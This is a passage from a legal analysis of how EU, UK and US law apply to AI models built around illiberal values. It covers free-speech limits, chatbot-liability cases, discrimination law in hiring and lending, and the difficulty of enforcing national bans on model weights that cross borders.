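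The government must present draft regulations or a progress report by 31 December 2026, but it seems to have other priorities. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) describes an agenda centred on children, including a ban on social media for under-16s from spring 2027.

New regulations would not affect most of what worries people about illiberal models. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that the power to make them does not cover answers that are dangerous but legal. Dukić and colleagues tested Arya and nine other chatbots and found that the most common harm in high-risk answers was agreeing with conspiracy theories, which is mostly legal in Britain. They recommend that regulators also consider harm that builds up over many conversations. British law makes it an offence to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexual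 orientation, but not sex, so even an extended Act would often not cover a chatbot's contempt for women.

The same Act does criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model that someone has adapted to create child sexual abuse images, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) explains. So a state can outlaw a model itself, as well as its outputs. This ban works because the images are illegal in every setting and the model exists to make them. The forum's model can also write lawful insults or help researchers build a hate-speech detector, so an offence of possessing it would mostly punish people for having access to opinions.

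### Is a chatbot's output speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech, so much depends on whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked obsessively with its chatbots, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' words were protected speech and that its users had a right to receive them.

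In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a model strings together should count as speech. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. She also let product-liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app, not ideas expressed in it. Her ruling was preliminary and binds no other court. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it.

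People who use AI to express themselves have a clearer free-speech claim. In August 2025 another federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election content, after a man who had used AI to make a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The elders chose the sermons and the forum's members wrote the posts, so both groups could argue that their models express their views. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Moody*, that setting standards for an automated feed can be an editorial decision, also supports their claim.

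Even if other judges follow Conway, a general ban on illiberal community models would probably fail. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that prosecutors had used to charge a teenager with burning a cross on a Black family's lawn. The city could ban threats and "fighting words", but it could not single out those that expressed views it disliked. A law against models that teach inequality would also single out a view, since it would allow models that teach equality. *Brandenburg* would be another obstacle, because it protects even advocacy of violence unless it is likely to cause lawless action at once. The elders could also argue that a law aimed at their doctrine violates their freedom of religion.

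The ruling in *Garcia* is more useful for suing over a defect unrelated to ideas, such as an app that fails to react when a child mentions suicide. None of this binds private companies, which may refuse a model under their own terms of service. The order against "woke" AI governs only what federal agencies buy, so it doesn't show what a ban could achieve either.

### Preaching inequality and acting on it

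The law is much stricter when someone uses a model to decide who gets a job. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by race, religion or sex, and other laws cover lending and housing. Britain's Equality Act and EU law impose similar bans. A sermon that women belong at home is lawful in all three places, but a bank would break the law in each of them if it used the elders' assistant to assess loans and turned down wives who had no letter from their husbands.

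Discrimination law is the strongest legal basis for limiting illiberal models because it avoids the questions that make the other laws uncertain. The court judges how the bank treated the applicant, so it doesn't have to decide whether the model's output is speech, who wrote it or whether a doctrine is reasonable. It also doesn't matter whether the model's values came from retraining or a system prompt, or what country it was trained in. The defendant is identifiable and has an address, records and money.

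It helps that people can test a model for discrimination. A tester could send a landlord's model the same rental application 200 times, switching only the applicant's name between one common in the majority and one common in the minority that the forum in Case B despises. A consistent gap would be strong evidence of discrimination. No comparable test exists for whether a model has made its users contemptuous.

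Companies that supply the software may be liable too. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for other companies. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

Some speech is so close to a decision that the law treats it as part of one. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973) the US Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements into columns for men and women, because the hiring they advertised was illegal. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a statement like an Italian lawyer's radio remark that he would never employ gay people at his firm can count as employment discrimination, even if the firm isn't hiring at the time. By that reasoning, the elders may teach that wives should stay at home, but their school could be liable if the assistant on its jobs page told women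 not to apply.

This protection has limits. American religious organisations may prefer to hire members of their own faith, and courts there will not apply employment discrimination law to a church's choice of ministers. EU law gives religious employers narrower exceptions. Applicants also seldom learn why they were refused a job or a flat. The AI Act's record-keeping duties should help with hiring and credit from December 2027, but private housing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

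An employer may also not know that its model is slanted. American law can still hold the employer responsible if a practice puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason, but a presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Rejected applicants can sue on their own if they can find out what happened and afford a lawsuit.

Discrimination law also doesn't govern families. It stops an employer from asking the woman in Case A for her husband's permission, but it gives her no claim against a husband who objects or a chatbot that agrees with him.

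### The three cases in three jurisdictions

The table covers only cases where each group runs its model openly and uses it only to talk to people. If a group used its model to treat people unequally in hiring, lending or renting out housing, discrimination law would apply in every column.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: the elders' assistant | Lawful. Deceiving a woman could fall under an AI Act ban if it is likely to cause her significant harm | Lawful, and outside the Online Safety Act if it only chats | Protected as religious teaching. She might sue if hidden information led to an injury |
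| Case B: the forum's model | Posting its claims can be a crime in Germany or France. Whether publishing the file is one remains unsettled | Posting its claims can be a crime if they are abusive and likely to stir up racial hatred. No law clearly covers the file | Lawful, unless someone uses it to make threats or incite violence |
| Case C: the party chatbot | Probably has to name its sponsor. High-risk duties begin in December 2027 | Has to carry an imprint. It may slant its answers, but false claims about a candidate's character can be an offence | May slant its answers. A party committee's public website must say who paid for it, and states may ban lies about how to vote |

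The verdict on Case A changes if the elders read what women ask the assistant. EU data-protection law gives extra protection to information about health and religion. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that the law covers the notes Jehovah's Witnesses take while preaching door to door, so it would very likely also cover a congregation that stored members' questions. In England and Wales, a husband who used the assistant to monitor his wife and cancel her appointments could be guilty of controlling or coercive behaviour.

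### Weights from abroad and models at home

These verdicts differ between countries, but a model file can move freely across borders. An American can lawfully publish the forum's model on an American site, and a German can download it a minute later. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and the British power over AI services can apply to foreign ones with links to the UK. Enforcing these laws abroad is harder, as the French prosecutors found when Musk did not appear.

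In 2000 Germany's highest criminal court ruled that Fredrick Töben, an Australian, could be guilty under German law for denying the Holocaust on a website he ran from Australia. German authorities had been able to arrest him because he had travelled to Germany. A similar ruling would have little effect on the forum's members if they stay at home and have no property in Germany.

Governments have more influence over companies that want to do business in their country. Lewis Silkin reports that after Ofcom took action against file-sharing services over child abuse material, several either blocked British users or began using software that recognises known illegal images. A host could likewise block users in a country where a model is illegal, but those users could get around the block by connecting through another country. The host could also look for exact copies of the model's file, but this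 would miss copies that had been compressed or slightly retrained.

Governments that can't keep out hateful models will also struggle to keep out dissident ones, which protects people from bad laws. Chinese rules on AI, for example, can't stop Perplexity from publishing R1 1776, the model it retrained to discuss the Tiananmen killings. If countries agreed to enforce one another's bans on models, a government could use a ban against its opponents, as can happen when governments ban parties.

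The law has the least effect when someone runs a model at home. The AI Act exempts personal use, and the new British power covers only internet services, so it would not apply to a model running offline. The German and French speech offences mostly concern statements that reach other people. Police could enforce a ban on private use only by searching computers for models with prohibited values.

Suppose the woman in Case A runs the elders' assistant on her own laptop, asks it about the job and then turns the job down. The employer would have hired her, the elders only taught their religion, and her husband only said what he thought. If nobody deceived or threatened her, no law in the three jurisdictions gives anyone grounds to intervene, even if ten years of the assistant's answers have shaped what she wants.
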